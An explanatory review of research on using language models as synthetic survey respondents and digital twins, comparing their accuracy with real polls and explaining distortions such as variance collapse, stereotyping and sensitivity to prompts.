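The demographic persona was barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer for everyone. The interview closed half of the gap between that guess and how consistently people repeat their own answers, and the interview and survey together closed two thirds. This is good evidence that detailed information about a person helps a model predict their answers.

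The information may not have to come from an interview. In a smaller comparison in 2024, interviews produced clearly more accurate twins than survey answers did, but that test withheld all answers from the same category as the question. In the revision, the twins could use answers to related questions, and the two sources tied. Most of the interview also seems unnecessary. Deleting a random 80 percent of each transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1 percent, and replacing the transcript with a bulleted summary lowered it to 68.7 percent. According to a model that checked 200 transcripts, the interview stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and provided a basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

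Neither source improved predictions of how people behaved in economic games with real money. Guessing the average choice for everyone was at least as accurate as using any of the twins. What people say about themselves apparently doesn't help predict how generous they will be.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before founding it, but made the revisions afterward.

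### Twins built from survey answers

Personas can also be built from survey answers, which are easier to collect than interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other matters. A language model acting as a person's "digital twin" receives most of that person's answers and predicts the rest, which come from classic experiments on biases in judgment. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins are about 72 percent accurate, which is 88 percent of the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again.

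Predicting people's answers to new questions was much harder. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 further studies of the same people and their twins. Each twin's prompt contained about 128,000 characters of its human counterpart's answers, yet the correlation between twins and people averaged only about 0.2 across 164 outcomes.

Digital twins can have high accuracy but a low correlation with people's real answers. If nearly everyone rates a product 5 or 6 out of 7, twins that always answer 5 will rarely be off by more than a point, but their answers won't show which customers like the product more. A company that wants to know this needs to look at the correlation.

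Researchers disagree about how much of a person's record to include. Park and colleagues found that a summary did almost as well as the full transcript, but *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summaries of the *Twin-2K-500* answers did worse than the full record. *Synthetic Personalities* proposes using the panel data that market research firms already hold, so they wouldn't need to run a special survey to build twins.

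In their Taiwanese study, Ku and colleagues tested how much a more ordinary survey helps models predict a person's answers. They gave each model five demographic characteristics and a person's answers to 28 questions, then had it predict the answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 46.6 percent for always choosing the most common answer. A statistical model that used only demographics reached 47.0 percent, so nearly all the useful information was in the 28 answers.

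A random forest, a much older kind of prediction program, did better still at 58.3 percent, but it had the big advantage of training on about 960 other people's answers to the same 14 questions. The language models had an advantage too, because their prompts included the whole population's distribution of answers to each question, which is what a pollster would be trying to find out.

### Training on survey results

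A researcher can also fine-tune the model on survey results. Suppose 62 percent of older women in a survey trust the police. The researcher prompts the model with a description of an older woman, asks whether she trusts the police, and trains the model until it gives "yes" a probability of 62 percent. The penalty is the same as in ordinary training, with survey percentages in place of word frequencies. This directly addresses the landlord problem, because the answers come from members of the group. The researcher needs results for many groups and questions, and has to hope that the training carries over to questions nobody has asked.

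*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a small model that trained on European surveys without any interviews or records of individuals. On new questions from the kinds of surveys it had trained on, its average error was 4.5 percentage points, measured by total variation distance. A statistical model based on demographics had an error of 5.1 points, and using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6 points. The small model was slightly more accurate than both, but getting the national figure already requires a poll.

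The advantage also disappeared on less familiar questions, where the small model had an error of 4.7 points and Claude Opus 5.5, with a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, had an error of 3.3 points. However, the small model can run on a laptop.

Fine-tuning on individual answers can help more than prompting. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews and responses. The model gave the same answer as the person 75.2 percent of the time, 2.4 points more than the best prompted twins. But the training data included answers to the questions it was tested on, which a researcher asking a new question would not have.

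### The case for synthetic respondents

The most obvious argument for the method is its low cost. Lam and colleagues estimate that their 60,360 synthetic respondents cost $604 with the usual procedure, or about one cent each, and half that with all the questions in one prompt. One of Argyle and colleagues' simulated datasets cost $29. Twins are more expensive to build because researchers have to collect data on each person. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. They recommend building twins this way only when researchers can reuse them for many purposes.

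Simulations are also fast. Park and colleagues needed a month for their first round of data collection. Lam and colleagues' faster procedure would take about 50 hours if the program handled one synthetic respondent at a time, and less if it handled several at once. A campaign could test a reply to an opponent's speech before the evening news, which is too soon for a good survey.

A pollster can ask synthetic respondents 500 questions in any order without boredom affecting the answers, or create thousands of personas for a group that would supply only a dozen people in an ordinary sample. Ku and colleagues point to the demand for such detailed, rapid measurement as surveys become slower and more expensive.

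The most convincing use of simulated respondents is pretesting a survey before people take it. Argyle and colleagues suggest using them to try out question wordings, choose among measures and find relationships to study further. A mistake at this stage does little harm, because real people will answer the final questionnaire. A pollster might discover that half her simulated respondents misread a double negative, and reword the question before paying human respondents.

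Researchers can't take simulated responses at face value. Models react to some changes in wording that people might not notice, as GPT-3.5 did when Röttger and colleagues replaced "opinion" with "view". Simulated experiments can also exaggerate how strongly people respond. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, the best-informed simulated twins typically produced effects 4.9 times as large as the real ones. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on that estimate would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed. The simulations were better at ranking the five effects, with a correlation of 0.92.

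Proponents also hope to represent people who don't answer polls. Even Pew's response rate is only 3 percent, and weighting can't always correct for the people who are missing. A pollster can create a persona for anyone in the census, whether or not that person would answer a poll.

*Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) tests a version of this idea with data from a German election study. The researchers fine-tuned small models on groups that are easy to survey, such as students, and had them predict the votes of everyone else. The fine-tuned models did better than models that were only prompted, and often better than conventional statistical methods. Much of the accuracy again came from party identification. In a simple statistical model, shuffling it among respondents lowered accuracy by about 31 percentage points, roughly four times as much as shuffling age. The researchers therefore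 ran some tests without it.

But the missing voters in that test had answered the survey, and the researchers had only hidden their answers from the model. People who refuse every poll may differ from them in ways that no survey has recorded. Many of these people probably also write little about politics, so a model may have learned about them mainly from what others say. A pollster who adds synthetic nonrespondents cannot tell whether they improved her estimate, except in elections, where the ballots provide a partial check.

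## How closely synthetic respondents match real polls

### What a fair test needs

It is easy to make a synthetic poll look accurate. If a researcher asks a model how Americans felt about the president last year, the training text may well have included the answer, because pollsters published it dozens of times. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a November 2026 report by the American survey company Verasight, explains that most tests of the method, including the company's own earlier ones, therefore can't separate skill from memory. An out-of-sample test can, because it uses real answers that did not exist or were unpublished when the model's training ended.

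A synthetic poll shouldn't have to match a real one exactly, since a second real poll wouldn't either. For a poll of 1,000 people and an even split, the average absolute error from sampling alone is √(2/π) times the standard error of 1.6 points, or about 1.3 points. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) call this the sampling floor in another Verasight report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* They estimate it for each question by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from Verasight's own interviews and measuring how far each draw's result is from the full set's. A synthetic poll that misses by 1.5 points is about as accurate as anyone could expect, but sampling can't explain a miss of 7 points. The floor is a strict standard, because real polls also disagree for reasons other than sampling.

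The topline can also be right by accident. Suppose half the adults in a town own their homes and half rent, and a survey asks whether the town should allow more apartment buildings:

| | Owners in favor | Renters in favor | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real survey | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Model A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Model B | 45% | 55% | 50% |

Both models get the topline exactly right, although A shows the two groups as sharply opposed and B shows them as nearly alike. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the errors for the two groups, the topline error is |*e*₁ + *e*₂| / 2, which can never be larger than the average subgroup error, (|*e*₁| + |*e*₂|) / 2. A synthetic poll can therefore be expected to do worse on subgroups than on the topline, and the important question is how much worse. Real polls are also less accurate on subgroups, with an average error of about 2.2 points for a group of 333 people,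 a third of the sample.

### Pew Research Center's verdict

In September 2026, Pew Research Center answered "not really" to the question of whether AI can stand in for human survey-takers. Chapekis and colleagues tested synthetic respondents called digital twins. They report that the twins, like Model A, did badly on Republicans and Black adults and exaggerated group differences. The twins also made some answers look nearly universal.

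False unanimity can mislead readers more than the size of the error suggests. Suppose 80 percent of people trust their doctor and 98 percent of the twins do. The error is 18 points, but the share who don't trust their doctor falls from one in five to one in fifty, leaving few respondents for anyone who wants to study why.

Michael Dimock, Pew's president, repeated this conclusion shortly before the midterm elections, writing that synthetic surveys "are not reliable substitutes for public opinion" (quoted in Bessette Pitney Text, *Why Polling Is Difficult This year*, 2026). Pew has a stake in this judgment, since it openly considers speaking to the public essential to measuring public opinion. Verasight has a more direct stake because it sells surveys of real people and would lose business if synthetic ones worked. But it has published its detailed prompts and its errors on each question,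 including the questions where synthetic respondents did well, so its work is fairly easy to check.

### Verasight's early tests

In its first study, in 2025, Verasight compared 1,500 real respondents with 1,500 personas that had the same demographics and party. It tried five OpenAI models, and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap one, did best. Two major later models, o3 and GPT-5, did worse.

The synthetic estimate of Donald Trump's overall approval was off by about four points, but the model counted about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of him as approving. If 55 percent of people disapprove, that alone would raise his approval by 11 points, so the model must also have made many mistakes in the other direction. Estimates for Hispanic and Black respondents were off by about 15 points on average. On a less familiar question, about limiting local zoning rules so that more homes could be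 built, the model put the wrong side in the lead and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* tested the obvious remedy of telling the model more about each person. The company added voting records and each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs. It also instructed the model to reason step by step and switched to GPT-5. Morris and colleagues report that predictions of the midterm vote improved, but predictions of Trump's approval got worse and predictions for an immigration question stayed badly wrong.

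Verasight then tested GPT-5 on coffee instead of politics in its *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*. The questions included which brands people had heard of and whether they would try several invented autumn drinks. Morris and Leff (2026) report in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* that the results were much worse than for politics. They suggest that training text contains much more about politics and elections than about who drinks what.

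For their own study, Morris and Leff invited other researchers to submit questions, which ranged from the state of democracy to whether respondents could beat a velociraptor in a fight. They put these to 2,000 American adults and to GPT-5.2, which answered as each of the 2,000. Across 52 questions with a single answer, the mean absolute error was 14.5 percentage points. It was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4. Individual questions differed far more than subjects did:

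| Question | Average error per answer option |
|---|---|
| Is it acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests? | 2.5 |
| Is capitalism working for the average American? | 3.4 |
| Would you visit a "Trump Land" theme park? | 3.8 |
| Is customer service getting better or worse? | 27 |
| Have you received inadequate medical care? | 30 |
| Do employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones? | 33 |

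Morris and Leff left questions that let people choose several answers out of these figures because the model did so badly on them. It usually picked one or two obvious options and ignored the rest. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40 percent of people had selected.

Morris and Leff also argue that the model made opinion look too even, because it gave rare answers too often and common answers not often enough. When they plotted synthetic percentages against real ones, the slope was 0.82 instead of 1. A slope below 1 doesn't prove their claim, because the slope equals the correlation between the two sets of percentages multiplied by the ratio of their spreads. If the correlation was 0.7, a slope of 0.82 would mean that the synthetic percentages were spread about 17 percent more widely than the real ones, and so that the model exaggerated how much people agree.

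### A stronger pipeline

In June 2026, Morris and colleagues reported a test meant to give the method its best chance. They drew 1,000 personas from census records of real adult citizens and added facts about each one's local area. To fill in what the census lacks, they used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each persona's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability that each persona would give each possible answer to 16 questions. The researchers weighted the results like an ordinary survey and compared them with the interviewees' actual answers.

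The mean absolute error was 6.6 points. This figure is the average per answer option, which flatters questions with many options because the same mistake is divided among more of them. For a question with *k* options, multiplying the average error by *k*/2 gives the percentage of answers that would have to change to match the real survey:

| Question | Options | Average error per option | Answers that would have to change |
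|---|---|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress? | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Approve of Trump? | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Iran operations a good use of taxpayers' money? | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Make high-skill immigration easier? | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| Make Washington, DC a state? | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Deport all undocumented immigrants? | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Raise taxes on corporations and high incomes? | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
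| Tax cuts, social spending or a lower deficit? | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Consider a candidate from a new party? | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The first two errors are close to the minimum expected from sampling alone, and Morris and colleagues call that result "genuinely impressive". On the Venezuela question, about a third of the answers were wrong. The error on the worst question was about twelve times the error on the best by this measure, and about seven times by average error per option.

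The errors for party groups were 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats, several times what sampling would produce and larger than the errors for most groups defined by race, age or education. Like Model B, this pipeline pulled both parties toward an even split, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated group differences. Either pattern can leave the overall result accurate. Part of the flattening may have occurred because the researchers predicted each persona's party and past vote with separate statistical models, which could easily create too many Democrats who had voted for Trump.

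Morris and colleagues tried to find out what would reduce the error:

- Going from 500 personas to 5,000 lowered it from 6.8 to 6.7 points, at ten times the cost.
- Having the model reason about each persona before answering lowered it from about 8.0 to 6.7.
- A smaller version of GPT-5.4 did about as well as the full one, and combining GPT with Claude left the overall error essentially unchanged.
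- Adding current news to the prompt made most answers worse, because all the personas moved toward the national opinion described in the news.

The first result is what we would expect if nearly all the error was statistical bias.

The researchers attribute 3.6 of the 6.6 points to mistakes in the personas' attitudes and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. But errors from two sources sometimes cancel, so their sizes can't just be added. If the two errors were unrelated, the model's contribution would be about √(6.6² − 3.6²), or 5.5 points. Correcting the personas' attitudes would then reduce the total error by much less than 3.6 points.

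The instructions may also have caused some of the errors. To avoid the missing "don't know" answers of the first study, the researchers listed topics in the prompt that many Americans have supposedly never considered. They told the model that "don't know" should often be the most probable answer to these questions for people who pay little attention to politics. The list included DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform and deportation policy, which were the topics of four of the five questions with the largest errors. Perhaps the researchers wrote the list because they already knew the model struggled with these topics. If not, the prompt may have made the method look worse than it is on the questions that seem to show its limits.

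One variant of the pipeline had a model research each question and estimate the national result, then shifted all the personas' answers halfway toward that estimate. If the personas average 40 percent support and the estimate is 60, the shift brings them to 50. This helped on questions about recent events, but it makes accuracy harder to interpret, because a model that looks up published polls can estimate public opinion correctly without simulating anyone.

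### The 2026 midterm elections

For its November report, Verasight used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to predict 14 competitive Senate races and finalized the predictions five weeks before the vote, so the model could not have memorized the results. It drew 1,000 personas for each state from a table of 21 million combinations of characteristics, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. The method still depended heavily on data from real people, though not on polls of these races.

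The comparison was with polling averages from the same day, and both were scored on the margin between the two parties:

| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count more than they would in a simple average. It also has a convenient property:

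(root-mean-square error)² = (average lean)² + (spread around the lean)².

The spread is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the synthetic respondents and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or 5.1 points, for the polls. So even if someone had known the lean in advance and corrected both sets of predictions for it, the polls would have predicted the differences between races slightly better.

The polls were more accurate than the synthetic respondents, but 14 races are too few to show how large that advantage usually is. A single extra miss of 20 points would account for the entire difference in root-mean-square error, and calling one more winner correctly is not a meaningful difference. The scores also use preliminary returns from two days after the election. A safer conclusion is that synthetic respondents did not improve on the polls for a type of question that Verasight considers close to a best case for them.

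The synthetic respondents mostly matched the CNN Voter Poll on the direction of differences between groups, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated the size of those differences. They did worst on young people, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who didn't vote in 2024, the groups for which party and past vote are least informative.

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, tried a more elaborate simulation for the House elections. Survey methodologists have long studied the steps people take to answer a question, such as recalling relevant facts and forming a judgment. The researchers built similar steps into their prompts. They gave each persona a biography and memories of important events, showed news to some, and then asked the personas whether they would vote and for whom. Finally, they used statistical modeling to turn the answers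 into national and district estimates.

The synthetic estimate was a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Polls can be wrong too, but if the House polls had leaned toward Republicans by the same 3.8 points as the Senate polls, the real lead would have been 12.5 points, still about six points below the synthetic estimate.

Jonaitis and colleagues point out that their additions moved the estimate in the right direction, since personas with only demographic characteristics were less favorable to Democrats. But a move in the right direction can overshoot, and the additions brought the estimate closer to the polling average only if the simpler personas had put Republicans ahead by more than 1.3 points. The personas that saw news favored Democrats more than the others did, though this difference was very uncertain.

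Verasight's estimates leaned toward Republicans and the other team's toward Democrats. The two teams covered different races and used different measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a pollster can't assume that synthetic voters always lean left and correct for it by subtracting a few points. The lean seems to depend on how the researcher builds the personas and asks the question.

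How closely synthetic respondents match real polls may also depend on the date. Verasight cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which the same prompt gave different results over three months. A difference between two synthetic polls taken a season apart may therefore reflect a change the company made to the model rather than a change in public opinion.

### Singapore and Taiwan

Most tests have used American surveys. Lam and colleagues got moderately accurate averages for Singapore, which is encouraging because English-language political writing gives the country much less attention. But the interviews took place between 2017 and 2022, years before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, so the model's training text could have included published results.

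Lam and colleagues then checked whether the same opinions went together in the synthetic sample as in the real one. They mapped each set of answers, placing two answers close together if the same people tended to give both. Even when aligned as closely as possible, the two maps had little in common. A model can correctly estimate how many Singaporeans accept divorce and how many welcome immigrants, yet be wrong about whether these are the same people. That may not matter to a pollster who wants only the two percentages, but anyone using the synthetic answers to look for groups of like-minded voters would find groups that don't exist.

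Accuracy also varied within Singapore. Tan and others, cited by Lam and colleagues, found that synthetic respondents were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

The Taiwanese study by Ku and colleagues has a result more favorable to the method. The random forest trained on other respondents' answers beat the three language models overall, but the gap depended on the subject:

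| Question | Language models' average accuracy | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would do most to improve welfare? | 67% | 66% |
| Did the government handle COVID-19 well? | 63% | 66% |
| Are relations with China improving? | 59% | 71% |
| Will the economy improve next year? | 44% | 52% |
| Independence or unification with China? | 23% | 56% |

On the first question, the language models matched a program trained on hundreds of Taiwanese answers, without having seen any individual's answer to it. The prompt included party identification, which largely determines which party a person considers competent. The ranking of subjects was also similar for all three models, so it probably reflects how Taiwanese opinion is organized more than the quirks of any one model.

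The question on independence was the big exception. People answered it on a scale from 0 to 10, which makes an exact match harder, but the random forest had to predict answers on the same scale. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models hedge on such a sensitive subject. But hedging would normally push answers toward the middle, and two of the three models gave answers that varied more than real people's. The models may not have learned where ordinary Taiwanese stand on an issue that has no close equivalent in Western politics.

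### Which questions work, and why

Morris and colleagues conclude that synthetic polls can reproduce the overall results on polarized questions that pollsters ask frequently. Because most heavily polled questions are also partisan, it is hard to tell whether this accuracy comes from memorized poll results or from learned patterns in how party shapes opinion.

A few of Verasight's questions help to separate the two. There were presumably no published polls about visiting an imaginary Trump Land, but the error was only 3.8 points. The personas stated whom they had voted for in 2024, which is nearly enough to predict the answer. Military operations in Iran and Venezuela were both in the news, but the Iran question asked for a judgment on a policy of Trump's, while the Venezuela question asked how closely people had followed events. Party largely predicts answers to the first but is of little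 help in predicting answers to the second. People write about health care constantly, yet the model's errors there were the worst of any subject, so a large amount of text on a topic is evidently not enough for accurate estimates.

Memory probably still matters for the exact percentage. A model can use party to predict that Republicans approve of Trump much more than Democrats do. Predicting that his approval is 38 percent and not 44 requires information about how independents and disappointed Republicans feel this year, which published polls contain. The Senate test fits this explanation, because without a memorized result, the synthetic respondents mostly got the direction of the group differences right but were well off on the overall level of support. The method has also estimated differences well in other research. Ku and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 simulated 70 experiments,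 and the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.91.

If the level comes from old polls, the estimate will be good only while opinion is stable. Suppose a president's approval stays near 42 percent for a year and then drops to 35 after a scandal. A model that learned the old figure will be accurate for that year, then miss by about seven points just when a new estimate is most useful. Looking up the latest poll is free and would have given the wrong answer only in the first month after the scandal. Synthetic polls should therefore have to be more accurate than the most recent published poll, and presidential approval nearly always has a recent one.

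A cheap substitute for polling would be most valuable on new questions, where pollsters have to judge in advance whether party affiliation will determine how people answer. Morris and Leff advise researchers to consider how well demographic traits are likely to predict an opinion before simulating it. Their advice is sensible but hard to follow. Verasight's best pipeline was off by nine points on deporting all undocumented immigrants, even though the idea is among the most partisan and most polled in American politics.

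## Why simulated groups come out distorted

Many of the mistakes synthetic respondents make recur from one study to the next, so a pollster can't average them away as they could most random mistakes. Researchers can partly trace the causes.

### Variance collapse

Simulated people usually disagree with one another less than real people do. Researchers measure this by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means equal spread.

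Some of the collapse is simple arithmetic. Opinions differ both between groups and within them:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages.

Suppose people rate a car ban from 0 to 100. Half live in the city and give it an average of 70, and the other half live in the suburbs and give it an average of 40. Within each group the standard deviation is 25. The total variance is 625 within the groups plus 225 between them, or 850, for a standard deviation of about 29. A model that answers 70 for every city resident and 40 for every suburbanite gets both averages right, but its answers have a standard deviation of only 15.

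Adding more characteristics to the persona has limited benefit, because demographics explain little of most opinions. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used an ordinary regression to predict Europeans' survey answers from five demographic characteristics. Within countries, the predictions typically had a correlation of 0.21 with the real answers. Regression predictions with that correlation vary only 21 percent as much as the answers do.

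A model can restore some of the missing variation by choosing its answers partly at random, but the added variation contains no information about individuals. The synthetic Europeans in the same study varied about 60 percent as much as real ones. When Wang ran the simulation again, 95 percent of the variation within countries was random change between runs.

Post-training is another likely cause, since it concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) measured this narrowing in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early version of ChatGPT. They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and had the model answer 30 times as each one, rating from 0 to 100 how warmly the person felt toward groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Democratic Party.

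The model's average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, and it mostly ranked the groups in the right order. But its answers varied much less than people's on some questions, especially those about racial and religious groups.

Researchers who use synthetic answers to plan a survey could interview too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would need to interview for an 80 percent chance of detecting that Americans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. The number was 129 based on the human data but 16 based on the synthetic data. It is roughly proportional to (standard deviation / size of the increase)². The increase was 7.8 points in the human data and 12.5 in the synthetic data, and the standard deviations were 31.4 and 16.1. The smaller spread alone cuts the required sample by a factor of 3.8, and the exaggerated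 increase cuts it by another factor of 2.6.

Newer models' answers still vary too little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) mainly used GPT-4.1 for the 19 studies of digital twins described earlier, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. Even with detailed personas, the twins' answers varied less than their human counterparts' on 154 of 164 outcomes. When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 personas with only demographic details, the spread of its answers was 70% of the spread among real people.

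Progress hasn't been steady, though. Park and colleagues found little collapse in the older GPT-4o with the same kind of persona. Models can also spread answers too widely, as two of the three in the Taiwanese study did on the question of independence. Researchers therefore have to check the spread for each model and question.

### When group membership explains too much

Simulated people hold more predictable combinations of opinions than real people do. Plenty of real conservatives worry about pollution, and knowing someone's view of abortion doesn't help much in predicting their trust in banks. In Park and colleagues' demographic simulation, the average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the real people being simulated. A single underlying dimension accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the simulated answers and 14 percent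 in the real ones.

Political scientists often want to know which characteristics go with an opinion, and distorted synthetic data can reverse their conclusions. Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to estimate how each characteristic, such as party, age or income, was related to ratings for both the personas and the real respondents. The synthetic and human estimates differed significantly for 48 percent of the coefficients, and 32 percent of those had opposite signs. A researcher relying on the synthetic data would therefore have gotten the direction wrong for about 15 percent of all the relationships. The model did best on ideology, generally made party too important, and did much worse on characteristics such as race, gender and income.

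*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) found a similar dependence on party in a wider range of models. The researchers compared synthetic answers to 30 policy questions with those of about 17,700 Americans surveyed in 2021. When they placed real and simulated people on one ideological scale, 26 of 27 models appear to have put the parties too far apart. Every model also had a larger typical error for Republicans than for Democrats. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its abstract counts 18 models while its tables list about 30.

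One explanation is that models learn about a group partly from what outsiders write about it, like the novelists and angry tenants in the earlier landlord example. According to Wang's summary, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that models prompted with an identity can portray a group as outsiders see it and also understate the differences among its members. These faults can occur separately, since a model could describe the average member correctly but make everyone identical, or describe a varied group with the wrong average.

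Peng and colleagues tested whether detailed personas overcome stereotypes. They rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between different sets of answers:

| Detailed twins compared with | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Twins given only demographics | 0.132 |
| The model with no persona | 0.175 |
| The real people | 0.252 |

The researchers conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographics. That is plausible, but the comparison favors this conclusion because one model produced all the synthetic answers, which would tend to resemble one another. People also change their answers from one week to the next, so even a perfect twin's answers would differ somewhat from its human counterpart's.

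Park and colleagues checked whether a simulation agreed more often with the real person or with a prediction from that person's demographics. When the persona was a short paragraph the person had written, the simulation agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. With interviews and survey answers, it agreed with the real person more often, by 3.6 points. Since the same model produced both results, its tendency to agree with itself can't be the whole explanation.

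A model that relies on party should be least accurate for people with unusual combinations of characteristics. Shor and colleagues say their results are much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but they tested this only with GPT-3.5, and the numbers are mixed. The average error was lower for Black Republicans (26.9 points) than for Republicans as a whole (29.5). But the model identified the majority's side on only 15 of the 30 issues for Black Republicans, compared with 24 for all Republicans. Black Republicans may be more evenly divided, so a smaller error is enough to put the wrong side ahead. The survey also included only 121 of them, which gives a margin of error of about nine points.

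Bisbee and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. Their synthetic Republicans expressed more extreme feelings about the parties and ideological groups than real Republicans did, and the exaggeration was especially large for Black Republicans. This is what would happen if the model's answers depended mostly on the word "Republican" and little on the rest of the description.

### Assumptions about whole countries

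Naming a country can have the same effect as naming a party. Wang tested this with 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered as 685 people from each country. Wang then removed or added parts of the personas to see which parts mattered.

For each question, Wang computed the correlation between the countries' simulated and real averages. With only age, birth year and gender in Qwen's prompt, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone gave the same result. The full set of 20 characteristics gave a slightly lower median of 0.44.

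Within countries, the models could barely predict individuals' answers. The typical correlation between a simulated person's answer and the real person's answer never exceeded 0.03, compared with 0.21 for the regression on five characteristics. The models evidently based every simulated Finn's answers, for example, on the same generalization about Finland.

To check that the country name mattered and not just the mix of people, Wang gave respondents the wrong country. On questions where a higher number meant more of the thing asked about, the median correlation with the respondents' own country was 0.34 with the wrong name, lower than the 0.40 with no name.

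Some rankings came out backward. The correlation was −0.73 on a question about whether gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt. A higher number meant less support, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers, without their meanings. Wang repeated 22 questions with the ends of the scale described in words. On questions with a reversed scale, adding the country's name made the rankings worse when the prompt gave only numbers, but with the descriptions it improved them on eight of the ten such questions in the main comparison. So a model can contain roughly accurate information about a country and still produce the opposite result because it applies the scale in the wrong direction.

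The study used small models with English prompts, and a larger model might know more about individuals. But it would also have to do better than averaging the real survey results of neighboring countries. In the study, that average ranked the countries about as well as the small model did, and its typical error was less than a third as large. Averaging requires survey data from the neighbors, which researchers who compare European countries generally have.

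### The model's habits in other people's answers

Peng and colleagues group the twins' faults into five distortions: variance collapse (which they call insufficient individuation), stereotyping, unequal accuracy across groups, ideological bias and excessive rationality.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics. This may have more than one cause. A model whose answers bunch together will miss people with unusual opinions, whatever group they belong to. Some groups also answer less consistently, which limits how well anyone could predict them. Park and colleagues found a gap of 3.5 percentage points between education groups in how often people repeated their own answers after two weeks. Their demographic simulation had a 6.9-point accuracy gap, so inconsistency could explain at most about half of it.

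The ideological bias went beyond left and right. The twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's health care. They also expressed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive, which makes them a particularly bad choice for a technology company that wants to know what customers think of its products. Peng and colleagues can't tell whether the bias comes from the training text, human feedback or the developer's instructions to the model.

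Adding detail to personas may introduce a political lean. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that richer persona descriptions led to more progressive results, which it calls a "blue-shift" bias. Park and colleagues, whose detailed personas consisted of people's own interviews and survey answers, found no such effect. On 92 questions related to ideology, their demographic simulation leaned left by 0.03 standard deviations and their most detailed one leaned right by 0.01, both negligible.

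Excessive rationality means the model's answers reflect more knowledge or better calculation than the person's would. When Peng and colleagues asked factual questions, the twins tended to answer them all correctly. The twins also did not show some familiar human biases. For instance, people often keep a form's preselected option. The twins did this in a well-known published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the published result was in the training text.

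### Results that change with the date and the prompt

A company can change its model while a study is under way. Bisbee and colleagues ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings differed from April's by no more than ordinary randomness would explain. OpenAI then updated GPT-3.5 Turbo on June 25, and the relationship between the April and July ratings became

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating.

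A group that a persona had rated 0 in April would get 19 on average in July, and one rated 100 would get 94. The researchers suspect that new human feedback had discouraged the lowest ratings, but outsiders couldn't check. The original version was available only until September, so nobody can repeat the first run today.

Shor and colleagues described the same 200 people to GPT-3.5, listing their characteristics in 100 random orders and changing nothing else. Depending on the issue, the highest and lowest estimates of support differed by 6 to 20 points. Estimated support for one abortion policy ranged from 21 to 41 percent.

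These ranges make the effect look larger than it typically is. Among 100 runs, the highest and lowest results will usually be about five standard deviations apart, and the standard deviations here were only 1.3 to 4.0 points. Some of this variation may not come from the order. If the model chose each of the 200 answers by flipping a coin, the standard deviation between runs would be 3.5 points. Repeating a single order 100 times would show how much variation the order adds.

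### Exaggerated or compressed differences

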